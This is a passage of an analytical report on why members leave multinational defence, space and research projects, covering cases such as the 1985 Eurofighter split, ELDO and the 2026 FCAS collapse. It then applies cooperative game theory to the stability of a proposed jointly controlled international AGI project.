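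DeVore and Weiss's comparison of France and Britain would be stronger if the two countries had faced similar choices. By their count, Dassault exported 1,717 of the 2,841 combat aircraft it built between 1960 and 1995. The three joint aircraft Britain helped build won 387 export orders, about a quarter of their total orders. Ritchie points out that Britain had also stopped making its own air-combat fighters. France therefore had more to lose from a joint project, and a French government with no ties to Dassault might have made the same choice.

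The British half of the argument is also weaker for 1985 than for some earlier cases. According to Warren's slides, British industry opposed joint development but lacked the influence to stop it. But Ritchie writes that British Aerospace and the German firm MBB had proposed a joint fighter before 1981. In 1985 British Aerospace mainly objected to working under Dassault and was happy to work with the other three, so the government didn't have to overrule it to join the Eurofighter.

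### Britain and the European rocket

When Britain pulled back from ELDO, the European Launcher Development Organisation, its alternative was to buy rather than build. The project began with Blue Streak, a British missile that the government had cancelled as a weapon in 1960 and then offered as the first stage of a European rocket. France was to build the second stage and West Germany the third. Britain initially paid almost 39 percent of the cost.

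By 1966 the estimated cost had more than doubled. The Labour government, which had inherited the project from the Conservatives in October 1964, warned the other members that Britain might stop paying. They cut Britain's share to 27 percent and capped total spending, and Britain stayed. In April 1968 Britain announced that it would contribute nothing beyond its existing commitments.

British ministers argued that American rockets could launch satellites more cheaply than a European one. That gave Britain a good outside option if it only wanted satellites in orbit. France valued an independent launcher more, partly because the United States could attach conditions to launching communications satellites that competed with American interests. American launches were therefore worth less to France than to Britain.

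The devaluation of the pound in November 1967, which led to broad spending cuts, was a closer trigger than the change of government, because Labour had already been in office for three and a half years by April 1968. Those cuts help explain why Britain stopped when it did, and rising costs and American launches explain why this project was easy to drop. The lower share agreed in 1966 kept Britain in for about two years, so renegotiation seems to have delayed the exit without removing the reason for it.

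Britain made this decision even though its firms built the first stage of the rocket, Europa, which fits DeVore and Weiss's view that British manufacturers had limited influence. The other members carried on without Britain's money, but Europa never put a satellite into orbit.

### The Franco-German-Spanish fighter

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017 in an attempt to build a fighter together after the split of 1985. Spain joined later. FCAS was to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter from about 2040 with a new aircraft, accompanying drones and a "combat cloud" linking them. Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie* gives an estimated cost of €80 billion to €100 billion.

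On 8 June 2026 Germany and France announced that they would not build the FCAS aircraft together. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners* reports that in July Macron confirmed the end of the joint aircraft and engine, while work on the combat cloud and some other parts was to continue. The programme therefore keeps the FCAS name but has lost its most expensive part. France is developing its own fighter with Dassault.

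By late November Germany had not chosen a replacement. Its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said on 9 November that the government planned to decide in the first quarter of 2027. One option is the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) of Britain, Italy and Japan, which aims to have a fighter in service by 2035. Another is a European project led by Airbus, which represented both Germany and Spain in FCAS.

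Official statements differ on the cause. In February, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, and that Germany currently did not. Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026) also reports Macron's reply that military needs had not changed and had included the French nuclear role from the outset. If Macron is right, different requirements can't explain why the project collapsed in 2026 and not earlier. But they reduced what the two countries stood to gain from a single design, which would have made other disputes harder to settle.

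Pistorius blamed the manufacturers and said the governments were not responsible. The details support much of this, though a minister whose government has just ended a project has an obvious reason to say it. Under a 2019 agreement, Dassault was to lead the fighter and Airbus the drones and the combat cloud. After Spain joined, Airbus represented two of the three countries, but Dassault still insisted on effective control of the fighter, and German industry objected to a smaller role in decisions. Antena 3 adds that the companies argued over revenue and that Dassault reportedly refused to give Airbus patents and sensitive information. Merz and Macron tried to broker a compromise in March but failed.

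Domestic politics explains less of this exit. Merz became chancellor in May 2025, about a year before it, but his government was still looking for other partners, so he was not giving up on a new fighter to save money. The dispute was mainly over control of the work and the technology, as in 1985, and different requirements made a compromise less attractive.

*The Death of FCAS*, an opinion newsletter by Julien, argues that Germany and Airbus had prepared their alternative in advance while blaming France. The timing partly supports this. In February Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said the company would support building two fighters if its customers asked. Within days of the June announcement, Airbus and seven other firms launched an alliance called Team Gen 6 to build a new fighter. But a company facing deadlock would reasonably make other plans, and Germany still had no agreed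 project five months later. Airbus seems to have had its alternative ready before the German government did.

Leaving was also fairly cheap. Julien puts the money committed at about €3.4 billion, roughly 3 to 4 percent of the estimated total. No demonstrator had flown, and FCAS was still largely a design when the partners ended it. Britain dropped the linear collider and the United States left ITER at the same stage.

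### Alone or as a group

A domestic shock should push out one member at a time, while under the theory of the core, a group can leave together for a project of its own. The evidence from the four breaks described here is mixed.

| Break | Went alone | Went together | Alternative at the time | Recent change at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-French aircraft, 1967 | France | Nobody | Dassault's Mirage G | No new French president |
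| Five-nation fighter, 1985 | France | Britain, West Germany and Italy, then Spain | The Rafale for France, the Eurofighter for the rest | No new French president or defence minister |
| ELDO, 1968 | Britain | Nobody | American launches | Devaluation and spending cuts |
| FCAS fighter, 2026 | France | German and Spanish firms | A French fighter, Team Gen 6 or GCAP | New German chancellor in 2025 |

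The 1985 break can be read as a lone exit by France or as a group exit by the other members, and the second reading fits the events in Turin at least as well. The four manufacturers had agreed on most of a design and how to manage it before their governments gave up on France. This is the clearest case here of a group leaving a larger arrangement for a rival project.

The evidence from FCAS is weaker. Singsit (2026) reports in *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse* that a group of Spanish firms joined the German effort. But Airbus already represented both countries, so their industries may have moved together because of how the company is organised. The group also consists of firms rather than states. Sprenger (2026) reports in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* that the firms' existing contracts were due to end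 in 2026 and that they wanted government money to continue. Until a government funds the group, nobody can say what it could achieve on its own.

Lone exits don't count against the core either, because it also applies to a single state. France in 1967 and Britain in 1968 each left alone, and each had an alternative. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need lone leavers with no better alternative, such as those in the research facility cases, or groups that left with no project in common. Ritchie mentions one possible example of such a group: the West German and Italian governments, which withdrew from a fighter project with Britain in 1982, apparently without a joint alternative. He doesn't say why they withdrew, but a shortage of money in both countries would produce the same pattern.

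### Whose payoff counts

An analyst who assigns each country a single payoff can miss the actor within it that makes the decision. Suppose a country can join a shared fighter program or build its own fighter, and three actors within it value the options as follows.

| Actor | Shared fighter | National fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 10 | 50 |
| Treasury | 65 | 20 |
| Defence ministry | 25 | 25 |
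| Country as a whole | 100 | 95 |

The country gains 5 overall by joining, because the treasury gains 45 and the manufacturer loses 40. But if the manufacturer can block the decision, the country stays out. The treasury could pay the manufacturer between 40 and 45 to accept joining, and neither would be worse off. Governments may find it awkward to pay a firm openly for work it will not do. A larger work share is easier to defend, but it takes work from the other members. France's reported demand for 46 percent could have been partly a way to win Dassault's consent.

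Other countries were divided in 1985 too. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the West German air force was happier with the result than the government in Bonn, because the air force wanted the heavier aircraft and the government wanted to work with France. In Britain, Heseltine was willing to give up some performance for a European project, but the Royal Air Force wasn't. Even French industry was divided. SNECMA seemed more willing than Dassault to work with foreign firms, although it would not go far without its government's backing.

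Germany faces the same problem after FCAS but has not yet decided what to do. Antena 3's *După eșecul proiectului franco-german, Airbus ar putea intra în consorțiul Marii Britanii* reports that in October 2026 Faury called joining GCAP a possible solution. In November the works council at Airbus's Manching plant, which represents employees there, rejected that option outright. According to Sözcü's *Avrupa'da işler karıştı*, the council argued that the existing partners had already divided the work, and it called for a German fighter project that other countries could join later. The council also warned that further delay would force Germany to buy more American F-35s and stop building military aircraft.

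The air force might accept an F-35 instead of a new European fighter, and the finance ministry might prefer it if it cost less. For the workers in Manching, it would be the worst outcome. Germany's outside option therefore depends on which of the three has the most influence when the government decides.

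## Modelling the stability of a jointly controlled AI project

Several researchers have proposed that governments build advanced AI together, as they built the accelerators at CERN. Whether members would stay in such a project depends partly on rules that its founders would write, including who pays, who votes and what a member keeps when it leaves.

### The proposals

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. Any state could join. Members would ban training runs elsewhere that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), and would restrict chip exports to states that stayed out. Members would share the benefits equitably, but only selected scientists would see the most advanced research. The paper sets no rules for voting or withdrawal.

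Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a specific design, although its author expects many of the details to be wrong. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Other governments and companies could buy in later.

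The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", which had agreed not to train frontier models (the most capable of their time) on their own. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

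The draft treaty in the appendix omits the condition about founders. Without it, if companies bought all the equity on sale and the reserved equity carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 voting shares, or 78 percent, enough to make even major decisions alone. The draft also has no withdrawal clause, but it schedules a renegotiation no later than five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

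Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, is a model for a jointly controlled AI project. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) recounts that the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes. European governments considered building a rival system but lacked the technology, so they accepted American control in return for a promise of new negotiations. Both sides expected the American lead to have shrunk by then. Under the agreement that took effect in 1973, the members capped the American vote at 40 percent and made it easier to set up separate regional systems. The other members' outside options had improved, and the terms changed without anyone having to leave first.

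*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, at a cost of €30–35 billion over the first three years. The initial members would come from the EU and the wider European Economic Area, along with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. These members would keep ultimate control, and later members might join at tiers with less access to sensitive technology.

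### What governments have founded

No government appears to have founded a project on the scale of these proposals. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced its launch on 2 December 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg plan a non-profit laboratory that would study models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science. A consortium of the states would be its shareholder, but each state must still complete its own procedures before joining. The laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

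EFAI has resources of just over €1 billion for its first phase, about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues wanted. The European Commission has also started RAISE, a scheme in which companies and foundations pledge models, data and computing time to scientists. The Centre for Future Generations, which published the CERN for AI blueprint, thinks RAISE could become its research hub. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the CERN model and calls for a single pan-European research centre.

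In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that China describes the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance. It is therefore a formal intergovernmental organisation, but not a consortium for building AI.

### Who could end a membership

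An analyst should begin by listing the people and institutions that could end a country's membership, rather than treating each country as a single player. For the United States in Forethought's project, the list would include the president, Congress and perhaps the company contracted to develop the models. Congress took the United States out of ITER in the 1990s against the Energy Department's wishes, so a model with a single American player would have missed Congress's role.

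The analyst should record what each actor gains from membership, what it can block, and whether the membership continues if the actors disagree.

Some of these actors may be firms. The American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, part of a German retail group, have promised EFAI €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. That could be up to four-fifths of the laboratory's initial resources. Losing AMD might therefore hurt EFAI more than losing one of the smaller states, and elections would not help predict AMD's departure.

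### Estimating the outside options

A group of states that left the project could train its own model, join a rival project, buy access to someone else's model, or keep using what it took with it. Its outside option is whichever of these is worth most after costs.

| Evidence | What to find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | How many processors the group could use without the others | The processors may sit at many sites, which makes a large training run harder |
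| Chips | Whether suppliers would still sell to the group | The answer depends on how the other members react |
| Staff | How many researchers would follow their government out | Nationality is a poor guide to where people want to work |
| Existing models | What the group could buy or download | The answer can change with each new release |

EFAI's members, for example, are considering whether to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year, or about 11,400 processors running continuously. They would reserve this time on public machines, many of which they would presumably keep if they left. A member government that left should therefore lose relatively little apart from its reputation and its access to the laboratory, whereas a state that withdraws from a half-built reactor can't recover what it contributed to construction.

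A European group would have a much weaker outside option if it left a project like Forethought's. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the EU is mobilising about €30 billion for seven large AI computing centres. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If that is roughly right, the Europeans could not replace the project's frontier models, although they might be satisfied with smaller ones.

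The rules for non-members also affect members' outside options. In Forethought's proposal, countries in good standing would receive some of the profits and could buy cheap, restricted access to the models. A small founder could stop investing, promise not to train frontier models and ask for the same treatment. It would lose its votes and most of its share of the profits. The benefits that persuade outsiders not to compete therefore also make leaving more attractive to members that would never have competed.

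### Substitutes for one member or for all

The three-member facility, which A, B and C value at 60, 50 and 40, shows why it matters which members can use a substitute. The facility costs 100, of which B pays 33.3, so B's net gain is 16.7. Suppose B can get a fraction s of the same benefit elsewhere for free. If B's payment stays at 33.3, B leaves once s exceeds one-third, because the substitute is then worth more to it than the 16.7 it gains by staying.

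If only B has this substitute, perhaps because of a national programme, A and C can keep B in by lowering its share of the cost. This works until s reaches four-fifths, when B would pay only the 10 that its participation adds to the cost.

Suppose instead that the substitute is an open-weight model, which all three members can download and run. The facility then adds only (1 − s) × 150 to what they could get for free. Once s exceeds one-third, this is less than the cost of 100, and no new division of the cost can save the project. If cost shares are proportional to benefit, all three members would want to leave at the same time.

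The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones is therefore among the most important numbers in the calculation. If a model loses half its value, compared with the frontier, for every year it is behind, the project would stop being worthwhile once open-weight models were less than about 19 months behind it. If a model loses half its value for every six months it is behind, the limit would be 9.5 months.

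Published tests can give an estimate of the lag but are little help in judging how much it harms a government. Last year's model may be nearly as good for drafting letters but almost useless for defending a power grid against attackers who have this year's model. Ministries in the same country could therefore disagree about whether the project was still worth its price.

The lag can also shrink unexpectedly. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that Europe should build its own institution, citing the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with comparatively few resources, as a reason not to assume that the developer with the most money will win. The institution's members should take the same example as a warning, because another newcomer could challenge them as DeepSeek challenged richer developers.

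### B's membership over several elections

Now suppose that B has no substitute, but each election gives it a new valuation, b. Every value between 0 and 60 is equally likely, regardless of the previous government's valuation. A and C stay as they were. B's slack on the old terms is b − 33.3. If p is the chance that B leaves after one election, the chance that it is still a member after three elections is (1 − p)³.

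| Rule | B leaves if b is below | Chance of leaving at each election | Chance that B is still a member after three elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost shares | 33.3 | 5/9 | 9% |
| Fixed shares, and leaving costs 15 | 18.3 | 11/36 | 33% |
| Members renegotiate without friction | 10 | 1/6 | 58% |

Renegotiation does better than an exit cost of 15 because it keeps B in whenever the three members gain by staying together. A larger exit cost could do equally well. Grabisch and colleagues justify an exit charge by the harm to the remaining members, who must run the agreement with fewer contributors. When B leaves, A and C together pay 90 instead of 66.7, so they lose 23.3. If B had to pay them that amount, it would leave only when b was below 10, as with frictionless renegotiation. Fixed terms with a well-chosen exit charge might therefore suit a project whose members can't renegotiate quickly.

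The effect of the charge also depends on who receives it. If A and C receive it, the charge only moves money among the members, and all three still do better by letting B leave when b is below 10. If leaving instead destroys something worth 15 to B, such as access to data that nobody else will use, the members are always better off together and could find terms that keep B in at any valuation.

These results depend heavily on how likely each valuation is. A uniform draw from 0 to 60 averages 30, which is less than B's fixed share. Under this assumption, the average government in B would want to leave, which helps explain why B seldom stays.

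| How elections change b | Fixed shares | Leaving costs 15 | Frictionless renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 60, equally likely | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| From 0 to 60, with values near 50 the most likely | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Any value from 20 to 80, equally likely | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 nine times out of ten, otherwise 5 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| From 0 to 60, but only the first election changes it | 44% | 69% | 83% |

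The table gives the chance that B is still a member after three elections. For the second row, the probability rises linearly between values of 0 and 50 and falls linearly between 50 and 60. In the fourth row, neither an exit cost of 15 nor renegotiation helps, because a government that values the project at 5 is below all three thresholds and one that values it at 50 would have stayed anyway. A negotiator would gain a great deal from a flexible cost formula if they expected frequent, moderate changes of government, but nothing if they expected rare, extreme ones.

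The last row matters for a technology that could split political parties for a generation. If B's first election permanently settles its view of the project, later elections add no risk that B will leave. Treating elections as independent would then greatly understate how long B stays.

A project with several democracies also faces several sets of elections. Suppose A's and C's valuations change in the same way, each ending up anywhere between zero and 1.2 times its present value. If the three elections were independent, all three countries would remain in the project after a single round only 9 percent of the time. A common shock, such as a frightening accident or a global recession, would make the countries more likely to all stay or all leave.

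Sakr and colleagues also calculate the chance that no partner loses money. This weaker test is useful for deciding whether to invest at all, but it is not sufficient for a project whose members can get AI elsewhere. If B had a free alternative worth 10, it would leave at any valuation below 43.3, even though it would still make a profit at any valuation above 33.3.

### What a leaver keeps

A state that leaves CERN can't take any of the accelerator with it. But the most valuable product of an AI project is a file of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies that file and has enough processors can run the model without repeating the training.

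Suppose that B could leave with a copy worth half as much to it as membership until the next election. With fixed shares, B would leave at every valuation up to 60. Even at a valuation of 50, it would gain 25 by leaving but only 16.7 by staying. With frictionless renegotiation, its chance of leaving at each election would double to one-third, and its chance of still being a member after three elections would fall from 58 to 30 percent.

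Being able to take a copy of the model weights would also affect when a member leaves. The United States left ITER, and France and Germany ended their joint fighter project, before anyone had built much. By contrast, a member that can take the weights does best by staying until a training run ends and leaving before the next payment is due.

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder part of the key material, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. This would prevent any single founder, even the United States, from leaving with a usable copy. But any six of the nine founders could unlock the weights together, whether or not the United States was among them.

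The cost of stability measures how strong that temptation could be. If any k of n equal members could secure a project's whole value, Bachrach and colleagues put the cost at n/k − 1 times that value. If six of nine members were enough, the cost would be half the project's value. It would fall to an eighth if eight had to agree, and to zero if all nine did. But requiring unanimity would let any one founder block the others from using their own model.

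The founders are not equal, which weakens the comparison. The United States would host half of the computing power, and every founder's leader would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. A breakaway group might have the weights but few machines to run them on. But if any founder can use the switches alone, it can threaten to stop the project whenever it wants better terms. Every founder would then be indispensable and could demand a large share of the gains.

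Encryption is also limited because the project has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a government with soldiers outside the data centre might be able to take them then. How well the arrangement works depends on whether hardware can keep the decrypted weights secret even from the people who control the building.

Know-how is even harder to withhold from a member that leaves. Hausenloy and colleagues would make scientists sign non-disclosure agreements and promise not to work on similar projects after leaving. But a government that had just left would have little reason to let its courts enforce these commitments against scientists it wanted to hire. Hausenloy and colleagues would also divide the research into compartments and vet results before sharing them with researchers from member states. A member that left would then know less, but members would get less for their money while they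 stayed.

Intelsat, by contrast, gave its members free access to inventions and technical data. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that a small group of founders might have full access to the technology and later members less. A reader commenting on the paper doubts that any multilateral project could stop the technology from spreading, and thinks this alone might be reason enough not to build one. That seems too pessimistic about a project with few members and strong security, but it fits one that many states can join.

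EFAI's founders want open science but have not settled the licences for results, models or weights. If they publish everything, a departure does little harm to the leaver or to anyone else, because non-members have the same files. Members would then be tempted to stop paying and wait for the next release. If the founders keep the weights private, both membership and a stolen copy of the weights are worth more.

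### Comparing the model with past exits

In formal international organisations, about one membership in 860 has ended each year, or about 0.5 percent per election if elections are held every four years. The 5/9 chance in the example with fixed shares is about 120 times higher. Either real governments' valuations seldom change as much as in the example, or something other than a fixed payment keeps members in.

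An analyst can't tell from the exit rate alone whether shares are fixed or renegotiated without friction. Suppose that most elections leave b at 50 and a few redraw it from the range 0 to 60. To produce the historical exit rate, about one election in 120 would have to redraw b if shares are fixed, and one in 36 if renegotiation is frictionless. An analyst who matched the exit rate but assumed the wrong case could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than three about how often large shocks occur.

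The estimated risk of losing a partner also depends on which past commitments an AI project resembles. If the eight partners of the United States in Forethought's proposal left as seldom as members of ordinary organisations, the chance of losing at least one within ten years would be about 9 percent. If they behaved like states that sent troops to military coalitions, where 19 of 143 contributions ended early, the chance of losing at least one before the project ended would be about 68 percent. Both figures assume that partners decide independently. A project that costs a large part of a science budget is probably more like a troop contribution than membership of an ordinary organisation, but its members may also fear being left behind, which governments that send troops seldom do.

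A better test would apply the whole procedure to old projects, using only what people knew at the time. For the European fighter in the spring of 1985, an analyst would estimate what France and each plausible group could build, then calculate the slack. The results should single out France as likely to leave and show that Spain had good reason to stay. Checking Spain matters because a method that predicted every member would leave would also identify every actual leaver.

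### Faster alternatives and dangerous rivals

Outside options changed slowly in the older cases. Intelsat faced competition from national systems in the 1970s, regional satellites in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, so its members had years to adjust. A single model release can change the alternatives to an AI project within months. A member that keeps its access during the usual notice period might therefore see another model finished before it leaves. Founders could cut off access as soon as a member gives notice, but members would then also lose the period in which they can settle their dispute.

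The exit cost can change just as quickly. The United States depends on TSMC in Taiwan for advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them, so the allies could punish an American exit by refusing to sell. Forethought notes that this dependence could end once the United States owned enough chips to build AGI. If a joint project put half its computing power in the United States, each delivery of chips there would weaken the allies' threat. The allies would do better to secure their voting rights early, as is generally true of members whose leverage is shrinking.

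A member might also leave because it expects to gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no other state could resist that member. A gains 20 from the facility. If A thought that going alone gave it a 5 percent chance of an advantage worth 500, its expected gain would be 25 and it would leave, but at 2.5 percent its expected gain would be 12.5 and it would stay. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of two, so the calculation is least reliable for the member whose exit would matter most. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments once one of them had such an advantage.

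A member that leaves can also become a threat to those that remain. France's fighter took export orders from the Eurofighter, but a rival AI programme might endanger its former partners' security. Suppose that B's departure harms A and C by 15, and that they would gain 10 from running the facility without B. They would end up with −5, so they should be willing to pay B up to 5 to stay, even if B contributed nothing.

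This increases the joint gain from staying together and also gives B a reason to look dangerous. If A and C paid, other members might start programmes of their own to win the same treatment. The remaining members might prefer to make leaving more painful instead. Forethought mentions in its 2026 proposal that some countries could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres if the United States built AGI alone. No consortium in the earlier cases had to consider such consequences of leaving, so past exit rates cannot be used to predict how governments would respond to them.

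### Is the core still useful?

A sceptic could conclude that shocks make core analysis useless for an AI project, because the answers in the table range from 9 to 100 percent depending on an assumption about future governments that nobody can check. The characteristic function needs a value for every group, but even members of one cabinet dispute what a frontier model is worth. Ministers who want to leave may never consider the national payoff. Hahn, the Austrian minister, could propose leaving CERN whether or not the core was empty.

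The thresholds are calculated from the costs and payoffs without estimating how likely a shock is, so they are the same whether a large fall in B's valuation happens once a decade or once a century. Bank regulators use stress tests in a similar way, to estimate how large a loss a bank could bear without predicting when one will come.

The thresholds also show which remedy suits which shock. Lower cost shares can retain a member that has found its own substitute, but they have no effect when everyone can download one. An exit charge can keep a member in the project through a moderate change of government, but it may fail against a state that expects to dominate the others after leaving, since that state may not intend to pay.

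The sceptic's objection holds for forecasts but is much weaker against using the core to compare rules before anyone signs. A claim that an AI project has, say, a 58 percent chance of lasting three elections would mostly reflect the assumed distribution. But founders choosing between six and eight keys for the weights, or between a fixed share and a renegotiable one, can see which leaves more slack without knowing who will win the next election.

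Even the thresholds depend on outside options, which can change with every model release. One careful estimate might serve a fighter aircraft project for several years, but the members of an AI project would have to repeat it before each large training run, when they commit the most money and a departing member will soon have the most to take.
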